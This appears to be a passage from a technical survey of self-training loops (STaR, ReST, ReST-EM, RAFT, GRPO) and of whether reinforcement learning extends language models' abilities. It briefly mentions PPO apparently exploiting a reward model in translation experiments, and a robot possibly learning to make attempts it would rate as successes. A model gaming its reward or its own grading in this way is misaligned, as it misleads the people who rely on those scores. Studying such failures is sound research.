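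*SimPT* suggests that the value model overfits when it has few attempts to learn from, which makes its labels unreliable. RECAP's original value model had first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The newer tests also started from much lower success rates than the original T-shirt experiment, and the chess test ran only one round. These tests show that RECAP's gains don't automatically carry over to smaller projects, but they provide little evidence about what several rounds would achieve.

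Some successors change the training loop. *SOP* (2026) runs RECAP continuously across a group of robots, so new attempts enter training without waiting for the next round. Physical Intelligence has also developed RL tokens, which are used to train a small reinforcement-learning policy alongside the large model. This can improve delicate movements within minutes or hours. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports that a method that freezes the large model in this way raised success at installing a screw from 20% to 65%.

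*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) gives the robot more independence. The robot looks at the scene, chooses a feasible task it has not yet mastered, and judges its own attempt. Its success rate across eight real tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. People made these final assessments independently of the robot's own judgments, which guards against the possibility that the robot had only learned to produce attempts it would rate as successful.

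## STaR and ReST: language models fine-tuned on their own correct answers

A person or a trained network has to judge a robot's attempt, but a short program can check a language model's answer to a math problem when the correct answer is known. The model can therefore make many thousands of attempts and have them all scored. Developers have built several versions of the loop for language models, all of which resemble an earlier method for board games.

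Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named that method *expert iteration* in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and applied it to Hex, a game where two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. A tree search runs 10,000 simulated games to choose each move, a neural network learns to imitate the search, and the network's suggestions make the next search stronger. A search guided by the network won 97% of games against the plain search, while a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The final system beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, in 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. Expert iteration also learned faster than REINFORCE from the same starting network. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, developed independently, used the same idea for Go. The language-model versions below have no tree search, and their "expert" is the model's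 own output with the wrong answers removed.

### STaR: keeping explanations that end in the right answer

Language models answer hard questions better if they first write out their reasoning, but few datasets contain written reasoning to learn from. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model produce its own. STaR stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner", and each round has four steps:

1. **Attempt.** The model sees about ten worked examples, then writes an explanation and an answer for each training question.
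2. **Filter.** The system keeps the explanations that led to the right answer.
3. **Rationalize.** For each question the model got wrong, the system shows it the right answer and asks for an explanation. If the new explanation ends in that answer, the system keeps it and deletes the hint, as if the model had found the answer alone.
4. **Retrain.** The system fine-tunes the *original* model on everything it kept, and the result makes the next round's attempts.

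Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and ran the loop until the model's performance leveled off. CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions with five choices each, and GSM8K contains grade-school word problems.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to answer without explaining | 60.0% | 5.8% |
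| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on the answers alone. The STaR scores are the best from each run, which inflates them slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the gains.

STaR's third test was adding two numbers of up to five digits. Before fine-tuning, the model got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. Without rationalization, it learned in stages and generally did badly on sums of one length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. A model that can add three-digit numbers occasionally gets a four-digit sum right, and that solution becomes training data. Similarly, in the bell-curve example in the section on reward-weighted regression, each round's successes moved the next round's attempts into a new range. With rationalization, the model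 learned several lengths at once. Its accuracy on two-digit sums rose to 32% after one round, and its overall accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds.

### What the hint changes

Without hints, STaR runs into the missing-actions limit. A question the model never answers correctly provides no training data, so progress ends when the model stops solving new ones. STaR also takes only the model's most likely answer to each question. A question the model would get right in 40% of random attempts may therefore contribute nothing, whereas exact success conditioning would train the model on the correct attempts.

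At first sight, the hint looks like another way to condition on success. If $x$ is a question, $y^*$ its right answer and $r$ an explanation, exact conditioning would draw explanations from

$$p(r \mid x, y^*) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y^* \mid x, r)}{p(y^* \mid x)}.$$

This formula gives more weight to explanations that the model might have written without seeing the answer and that make the right answer likely. A model given the answer as a hint samples from a different distribution, $q(r \mid x, y^*)$, which can include reasoning it would almost never produce alone. Suppose the model writes a certain explanation and the right answer once in a million attempts without the hint, and once in ten with it. A policy gradient that learned from the hinted attempt would have to correct for this difference by giving it one hundred-thousandth of its normal weight, but STaR gives it full weight.

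Leaving out this correction lets rationalization get past the missing-actions limit, but it also weakens the filter, because almost any explanation can end in the correct answer once that answer is in the prompt. The hint therefore works best where the explanation has a fixed form that is hard to fake, like the column-by-column working for a sum. On GSM8K the hint made little difference, because rationalization supplied usable explanations for only 0.5% of the training questions.

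### Right answers from bad reasoning

The filter checks the answer but not the reasoning. On a question with five choices, a guess is right a fifth of the time. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20% of questions and always gets those right. On the rest, it writes an irrelevant explanation and guesses. It answers 36% of questions correctly, and 44% of the explanations that pass the filter are irrelevant.

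Further rounds of exact success conditioning on the same questions would never remove these worthless explanations. After one round, the model has learned the right answer to every training question, whatever explanation comes before it. Both kinds of explanation then always lead to the right answer, so their shares stay the same. If each round used new questions instead, the guesses would still fail four times in five, and the worthless share of the kept explanations would fall from 44% to 14% and then to 3%. Real fine-tuning memorizes less completely, so its results should fall between these two cases.

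Zelikman and colleagues found such explanations in STaR's output. Some restated the question in place of an argument, and others were on topic but gave no reason for the answer. The explanations still improved on average. On questions the model answered correctly both before and after training, human raters were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, made the model reach right answers through wrong reasoning more often, and models trained on those answers did worse. On addition problems, the written steps turned into nonsense.

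### ReST: one batch, rising thresholds

Many tasks have no single right answer. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, worked on translation, where a *reward model*, a network trained to predict human ratings, scores each attempt. Generating translations was the expensive part, so they designed ReST to use each batch several times:

1. **Grow.** The current model writes many translations of each sentence, and the system adds them to the original human translations and scores them all.
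2. **Improve.** The system keeps the translations that score above a threshold and fine-tunes the model on them.
3. **Repeat Improve.** The system raises the threshold, for example from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and fine-tunes the latest model on the smaller set that remains.
4. **Grow again.** The last model produces a new batch.

The table shows average reward-model scores, out of 100, for translation from German to English.

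| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps after the last | 83.1 |
| PPO | 71.6 |

Most of the first Grow step's benefit came from the filtering. This fits Karwowski and Douglas's result that, when actions have deterministic outcomes, a stricter definition of success can replace repeated rounds. A higher threshold provides some of the benefit of another round without any new samples. But it can only select from translations already in the batch, and each increase leaves fewer of them, so Gulcehre and colleagues lowered the learning rate at each step to limit overfitting. The second Grow step supplied new candidates from a better model and added 5.3 points, but only 0.8 on another dataset.

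Using the same threshold for every sentence also favors easy sentences. An easy sentence may have hundreds of translations that score above 0.95 while a hard one has none, so the hard sentence drops out of training when the filter is strictest. Exact success conditioning would instead improve the model's translations of each sentence separately.

PPO scored less than a point above the starting model, while its score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, fell by almost eight points. This suggests that PPO was exploiting the reward model, or that the setup, which came from an earlier study, suited it badly. The result is therefore weak evidence that copying successes beats policy gradients.

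ReST had a milder form of the same trouble. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the starting model, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model, and they favored a single Grow step even though the reward kept rising with a second. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model becomes less accurate as the translations move away from those it learned to judge. (A later section takes up learned gaming of rewards.)

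### ReST-EM: how many rounds help

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, returned to tasks with checkable answers. Their method, ReST-EM, takes its name from expectation-maximization, the statistical procedure behind reward-weighted regression. It has three steps:

1. **Generate.** The model makes 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition math problems from a dataset called MATH, or 64 attempts at each of 2,342 programming problems from APPS.
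2. **Filter.** The system keeps the correct attempts, up to ten per problem.
3. **Retrain.** The system fine-tunes the original model on these and uses the result for the next round.

The limit of ten changes what the method optimizes. A problem the model solves in 30 of 32 attempts has the same weight as one it solves in 10 attempts, and ten times the weight of one it solves once. Problems with a success rate above about a third are therefore weighted equally, as in maximum likelihood, while those below it are weighted in proportion to their success rate, as in REINFORCE.

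Singh and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models. On MATH, the largest model's test score was 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. To check whether the rounds themselves mattered, they also ran a single round with three times as many attempts per problem, which scored 40.3%, 1.6 points below three rounds. That difference is small, and repeating the runs was too expensive. In a related test, training on 4,000 problems gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000, which gives some idea of the noise.

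On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second round lowered the test score. Performance on the training problems rose steadily for both MATH and APPS, so the models were overfitting. APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH, which is probably why the models overfit sooner on it.

Russo's analysis showed that if the model copied its correct answers exactly, one round would in theory solve every training problem within its reach. Later rounds can therefore help only by making up for imperfect copying, solving problems that no earlier attempt solved, or finding solutions that carry over better to new problems.

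ReST-EM left out rationalization because in early trials hints had greatly increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning. It sampled at a temperature of 0.7, although this had harmed STaR. The tasks and models may explain the difference, since a guess rarely produces the right answer to a competition problem and PaLM 2 was a far stronger model than GPT-J.

### How the three depart from exact conditioning

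| | STaR | ReST | ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per question | One, the most likely | Many | 32 or 64 |
| Success | Right answer | Score above a rising threshold | Right answer, or code that passes its tests |
| Hints | Yes | No | No |
| Model that each round fine-tunes | The original | The latest | The original |
| Uses of each batch | One | Several | One |
| Human-written answers in the training set | No | Yes | No |

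In the exact theory, a round can fine-tune either the original model or the latest one with the same result, because a perfect fit depends only on the data, but the choice matters a lot when data is limited. Singh and colleagues found that both choices did about equally well on APPS, but restarting from the original did much better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems they had not trained on. Repeatedly fine-tuning the latest model lets small distortions accumulate. Restarting avoids this but risks losing skills, which may have happened to the file-cleaning models in the section on filtered cloning.

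Singh and colleagues also found that a model's own solutions can be better training material than human ones. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on human solutions to about 5,000 problems and another copy on the model's own correct solutions to the same problems, with one solution per problem in each case. The second copy did better, and they suggest this is because the model's own solutions are closer to what it would normally write.

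*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) suggests why this closeness might matter. Fine-tuning on someone else's answer $y^*$ is equivalent to a policy gradient that rewards only an exact match and multiplies the reward by $1/\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. An answer that the model would give 1% of the time gets a weight of 100, so training pushes hardest toward the answers the model is least likely to give. When the model samples its own answers, it produces that answer only 1% of the time, which cancels the extra weight. A better source of answers can still outweigh this advantage. A smaller PaLM 2 model improved more from training on the largest model's solutions than on its own, probably because the largest model had solved more of the problems.

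### Copying successes against full reinforcement learning

STaR and ReST-EM discard every wrong answer. Researchers long assumed that methods that also learn from failures would do much better. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* using RAFT, a version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. RAFT works in small batches and always continues from the latest model. In each round, the model answered 1,024 math problems four times each. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) classes RAFT as a form of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, consistent with the identity from the section on filtered cloning.

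Xiong and colleagues also tested RAFT++, which uses the same probability ratio as PPO and GRPO to correct for data generated by an earlier version of the model. It clips the ratio so that no single token dominates the update. The table shows average scores on three math benchmarks.

| Method | Trains on failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
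| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models and beat PPO and REINFORCE. Correcting for old data improved results more than learning from failures did. Without clipping, however, RAFT++ did worse than plain RAFT.

The near-tie is less surprising once we look at the mathematics. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so raising some must lower others, and the average of $\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)$ over a model's own attempts is exactly zero. For any constant $b$, it follows that

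$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(\tau) - b)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 therefore doubles the length of the average step without changing its direction. With unlimited fresh attempts, the model would learn nothing from failures that it could not learn from successes alone. Any difference must come from using a few attempts at a time, taking several steps on each batch, or how a method weights easy and hard questions.

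GRPO weights each attempt by how it scores relative to the others at the same question, whereas RAFT gives every right answer a weight of 1. If one answer in four is right, GRPO gives it a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If three are right, each gets 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) brings part of this adjustment to ordinary fine-tuning by weighting each reference answer by one minus the model's current chance of success, so questions the model has mastered hardly count.

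### What failures add

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed down and fell behind. Its entropy dropped quickly over the same period, meaning its answers became much less varied. Xiong and colleagues conclude that failures help a model keep exploring.

This could happen, for example, on a question that the model answers correctly 99% of the time, where all four attempts are right in 96% of batches. GRPO then gives each attempt a weight of zero and makes no change. RAFT makes all four more likely, although they all earned the same reward. RAFT's changes average out to zero, but each one moves the model toward the wordings it happened to sample. Variety then disappears by chance, as in the Wright–Fisher process, even when all the wordings are equally good.

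Looser clipping can also slow this loss of entropy, even when the model trains only on correct answers. When Xiong and colleagues let RAFT++ raise a token's probability further before clipping took effect, its entropy fell less and it performed better late in training.

Training on failures can also do harm. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, all four attempts fail in 96% of batches. Plain REINFORCE, with a reward of −1 for failure, then makes all four answers less likely, though the batch gives no evidence about what should replace them. In tests on the Llama model, dropping questions on which every attempt failed improved REINFORCE more than any other change. Dropping the questions the model always got right did little by itself. Dropping both kinds produced a method called Reinforce-Rej, which scored 56.4 on the Qwen model and 28.5 on Llama, level with GRPO.

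Xiong and colleagues infer that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mainly because it ignores questions whose attempts were all wrong. But in one of their tests, REINFORCE did not improve when the only change was to subtract each question's average reward, which also gives zero weight to questions whose attempts all had the same result. So the benefit can't come from ignoring those questions alone, and it may depend on how the remaining ones are weighted.

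Other methods use failures without training the model to avoid them. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes one such method, V-STaR. It uses pairs of right and wrong solutions to train a verifier, a separate model that judges answers, while the model that writes the answers still imitates only the right ones.

### Getting more out of a fixed batch

RAFT++ shares its main idea with a method by Qin and Springenberg, whose bound explained why imitating a fixed set of successes can raise the success rate. The bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the policy that produced the data. To tighten it, they weight each example by how much more likely the current model is to produce it than the original policy was. The policy gradient can then use old attempts, because

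$$\nabla \rho = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

In the two-armed bandit, plain imitation of one batch stopped when the policy played the better machine 50.5% of the time. With these weights, training keeps following the true gradient. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which tested the method, clipped the weights to between 0.2 and 1.8, as in the original paper. With those limits, the bandit policy would stop at about 90%. The weights therefore improve the policy far more with the same batch, but they can't add successes that the batch lacks.

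Qin and Springenberg report a score of 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after training on curated solutions. That is 20 of only 30 problems, and Xiong and colleagues left the competition out of their own comparison because the results were too noisy. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that the weighted method trained about as smoothly as the paper's own method but performed worse at the end.

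### Rejection sampling in a modern training pipeline

Developers often combine the two approaches. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, in four stages. It first fine-tuned a base model on a few thousand long worked solutions, then applied GRPO to problems with checkable answers. Next, it sampled many solutions from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set. Finally, it trained this model with reinforcement learning.

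The third stage is essentially one round of ReST-EM, except that the attempts come from a model already improved by reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling here mainly transfers what the model learned through GRPO to a fresh copy, without the mixed languages and poor formatting that remained after GRPO. It also lets the developer add other abilities.

*ReST-RL* (2025) filters a model's earlier attempts for promising partial solutions before generating the answers it trains on. The model continues from these partial solutions and is trained on the new continuations with a version of GRPO. The filter only selects starting points, so the model never has to copy the endings of its earlier attempts. On several programming benchmarks, this did better than GRPO alone.

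These combinations make the usual labels an unreliable guide to how a model acquired its behavior. DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller models on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. These models were trained only by imitation, but most of the examples came from a policy trained with reinforcement learning and had been filtered again for success.

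## Whether repeated training takes language models beyond what they could already do

The loop clearly makes language models answer more questions correctly. But a model's score can rise even if the original could have reached the same correct answers with more attempts.

The claim that repeated training improves a model can mean three things, which are easy to confuse. The model may reliably solve problems it used to solve occasionally. It may join steps it already knew into solutions it could not previously complete. Or it may produce a step that the original model would practically never have produced. Exact success conditioning never gives probability to an output that had none under the starting policy, so in theory only the first two are possible. In practice, a model gives almost every output some tiny probability, so the dispute is about how many attempts to allow the original model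 before concluding that it can't solve a problem.

### What pass@k measures

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

$$1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and its overall score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model solves each problem in a set on 1% of its attempts. After training, it solves 80% of the problems nine times in ten and never solves the rest.

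| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 72% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |

The original model overtakes the trained one at 161 attempts. The trained model is still the better choice for someone who needs one good answer, but someone with an automatic checker and plenty of computing power would solve more problems with the original.

The example also shows why training can narrow the range of problems a model solves. If a model stops solving a problem that it used to solve 1% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem falls by one percentage point, but its pass@256 falls by 92. A method that maximizes the average success rate therefore gives little weight to preserving rare successes.

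### The case for a ceiling

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The math tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, on problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to the AIME competition. Other tests covered programming, and math problems with pictures.

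The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models matched and then outperformed them. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than the trained one at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems:

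| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Exact success conditioning could not lower pass@256 on the training problems, because it never reduces the chance of success on any of them. The losses must come from how real training departs from the exact case. Real training uses only a few attempts per problem, and a change that helps the network with one problem can hurt it on another.

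The trained models mostly solved problems that the original models could solve too. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 with many attempts. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original missed. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found the same imbalance across the benchmarks they examined. More questions had a verified solution only before training than only after it.

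This is strong evidence that training made these models sharper, but weaker evidence that it added nothing new. Yue and colleagues report that the trained model's solutions were quite predictable to the original model. However, they checked only two AIME problems, and their measure, perplexity, averages over every token. In a 1,000-token solution, one decisive token with a probability of one in a million would raise perplexity by only about 1.4%.

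Their tables also contain exceptions to the crossing pattern. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and on a set of 500 math problems, all six versions still solved one to six more problems than the original when given 256 attempts at each.

Distillation gave a different result. A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat the model it started from at every number of attempts. Imitating a stronger model can teach a model steps it would hardly ever find by imitating itself.

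### Right answers by luck

Pass@k counts correct answers, so a model with enough attempts can get a problem right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. When they checked only the answers, the original model caught up as usual when given enough attempts. When they also checked the reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was largest on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the original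 model's training data ended.

They also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a fifth of a model's attempts at a question use sound reasoning and always succeed, while the rest are guesses that succeed a fifth of the time. GRPO then gives sound attempts an average weight of +1.33 and unsound ones −0.33. A correct guess gets as much weight as a sound solution, but most guesses are wrong. The argument covers only reasoning that the model already samples, so it explains sharpening but not the discovery of new steps.

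Luck probably accounts for much of the original model's apparent recovery on the AIME, but not for the general pattern. Yue and colleagues read the correct solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school questions and for five of six AIME questions. Lucky guesses can't explain the programming results either, since a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess. Wen and colleagues relied on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning, and found no advantage for the trained model on Minerva.

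### Training for longer

In another reply, *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. They observed new reasoning patterns after training, although pass@k also fell in some cases. They suspected that earlier experiments had used too narrow a range of tasks, often only math, and had stopped before the model could explore enough.

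The bell-curve example in the section on reward-weighted regression shows how this could work, because a test after only a few rounds would have missed most of the improvement. But more steps alone are not enough, since coverage kept falling as training continued in the experiment by Yue and colleagues.

*AuXSpec* (2026) notes that prolonged training reportedly expands coverage most where the starting model is weak, and its own results are a clear exception to the crossing pattern. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write program specifications that a computer can run. On about 300 test problems, the model solved 85.7% within 256 attempts before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier version did not, and failed on one that the earlier version solved.

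The gap between the trained model and the earlier version shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. The earlier version might have solved more with further attempts. If it could solve a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it would still fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested a successor called ProRL v2 along with 19 other released models. Yang compared each with the model it started from and divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

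- **Finishing** is the gain from completing more answers within the token limit. An unfinished answer counts as wrong.
- **Reliability** is the gain from being right more often once an answer is complete.
- **Reach** is the gain from problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus what the starting model scored on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight.

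Under the 8,000-token limit used in its training, ProRL v2's entire gain on physics problems came from finishing its answers more often. Such gains can disappear when the starting model is allowed more tokens. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the starting models within 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models solved 68% of these problems and the starting models solved 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved 80%.

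For 16 of the 20 trained models, the starting model already finished nearly all its answers within the limit used in training. Reliability rose in all 16 cases. Reach never rose by more than 2.1 points for any model on any of the four problem sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just five held up after more sampling or a closer reading.

Yang looked directly for new steps in problems that a starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts and its trained version solved more often. A language model identified the step that made the trained model's solution succeed, and a second reader searched for that step in the starting model's other attempts. The reader found it in all 26 cases where the step mattered. The starting model had often written the step even in wrong solutions but had not carried it through.

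These results are strong evidence against the idea that current training regularly adds new steps, but the method may understate reach because it excludes any problem on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once. Counting those problems as unsolved when the starting model never got them right raises the reach of ProRL v2 to 6.7 points. The starting models had also learned to reason at length before this training, mostly by imitating stronger models, so they may have had less left to discover.

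### Gains hidden by losses

Overall pass@256 can fall even as a model starts solving new problems, if it stops solving a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 20 passes through a set of math problems. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number that it had been able to solve became unsolvable in 256 attempts.

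They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. One success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of about 12.5%, and at that rate the chance of 256 straight failures is around one in 700 trillion. More training on such a problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it still changes the network. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

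Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks. RAFT would have skipped these problems because there was no success to copy, and STaR could have used them only by giving the model hints. Chen and colleagues gave no hints, so their training could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely.

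This can help when one mistake dominates. Suppose 90% of a model's attempts at a problem make the same error and 0.1% succeed. If training removes the error and the other attempts keep their proportions, the success rate rises tenfold to 1%, and pass@256 goes from 23% to 92%. The correct solution was always in the model's support, but the model now has a realistic chance of producing it. (With unlimited fresh attempts, failures would teach nothing extra, but with eight attempts at a very hard problem they are often all there is.)

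Chen and colleagues turned this into a training method that concentrates on problems with few or no successes. The table shows pass@256.

| Test | Original model | GRPO | Training focused on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The new method almost exactly matched the original on two other benchmarks. Its only large gain was ten points on the AIME, which is three problems out of 30. So the method mostly prevented losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that keeping a model's existing coverage does not expand it, and says that expansion needs something more, such as distillation, search, tools or a curriculum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum. In STaR, success on shorter addition problems similarly made longer ones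 solvable.

### Joining known skills into longer solutions

The best evidence that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities comes from a task whose skills the researchers could control. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 operations on strings of letters, such as removing vowels or rotating the string, and gave them meaningless names like func_16. In the first stage, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned what each operation does. In the second, it had to predict the result of applying one operation to the output of another, with the operations identified only by name.

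The researchers tried several kinds of training in the second stage and tested the resulting models on combinations of operations not used in that stage. One kind was repeated filtered cloning, the simplest form of the loop.

| Second-stage training | Two operations | Three operations |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single operations | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Repeated imitation of correct answers, on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
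| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

On the harder problems, the starting model did not catch up when given more attempts. With five operations, a model trained by reinforcement learning on single operations and pairs led the starting model by 4 points at one attempt and by about 25 at 1,024. On problems with one or two operations, the gap shrank with more attempts, as usual. Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues got pessimistic results partly because they tested on problems the original models could already solve, which left little need to learn a new skill.

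The models also failed in different ways. On problems with three operations, the starting model and the imitation-trained model ignored the combination more than half the time, for example by working out only one operation. The model trained by reinforcement learning on pairs never did this, and most of its errors came from getting a single operation wrong.

The skill carried over to Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the game's basic arithmetic solved 17% of three-number problems. It solved 35% after reinforcement learning on combining string operations, with no further practice at Countdown. A model that had learned to combine string operations but not the basic arithmetic failed completely.

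Imitation did surprisingly badly here, given that RAFT++ in the previous section came within a point of GRPO by learning only from successes. The two methods in this experiment differed in several ways. Reinforcement learning sampled 16 attempts at each of 16 problems, updated the model, and then sampled new attempts. Imitation gathered a large set of answers before each round of fine-tuning and used a learning rate 20 times as high. Reinforcement learning also used failures and skipped problems on which every attempt had the same result. The experiment shows that this version of the imitation loop failed, but not which of these differences was responsible.

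*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* found a similar split in another artificial task, in which a small model applied rules to transform strings of symbols. Imitating correct answers helped only at first. With reinforcement learning, the model came to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. The researchers controlled the pretraining data, so they could rule out that the model had seen the longer solutions before.

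In other experiments, models trained on single skills did not reliably learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate math skills, often to more than 69% accuracy, and found that they usually failed at problems that needed two skills together. On problems that needed a different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills, and their own model trained on single operations failed in the same way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the single skills, but training on single skills was not always enough for combined tasks.

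*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' results. It trained a model on chains of three to five algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning helped considerably if the model had already seen some two-problem chains during fine-tuning, but otherwise it did not help at all, even though the model could solve each problem separately.

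The length of the training problems might explain the conflict. Suppose a model correctly passes a result from one part to the next only 10% of the time. It then solves up to 10% of two-part problems, so reinforcement learning has some successes to reward. A five-part problem needs four such transfers, so the success rate falls to at most one in 10,000, and a typical batch contains no successes to reward. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, while *Select and Improve* started with longer chains. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

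These results support the claim that training lets a model complete longer solutions. The model could already perform every operation, and it learned to apply them in order. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how sharpening alone can produce this gain. If every step must be right, the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length.

| Chance that each step is right | 100-step solution | 1,000-step solution |
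|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 in 10²³ |
| 99% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |

If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, no realistic number of attempts would produce the 1,000-step solution, but at 99% a large search with an automatic checker probably would. A pass@k test would then show the trained model solving a problem that the original model couldn't realistically solve, even though no individual step was new.

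### Open problems solved in 2026

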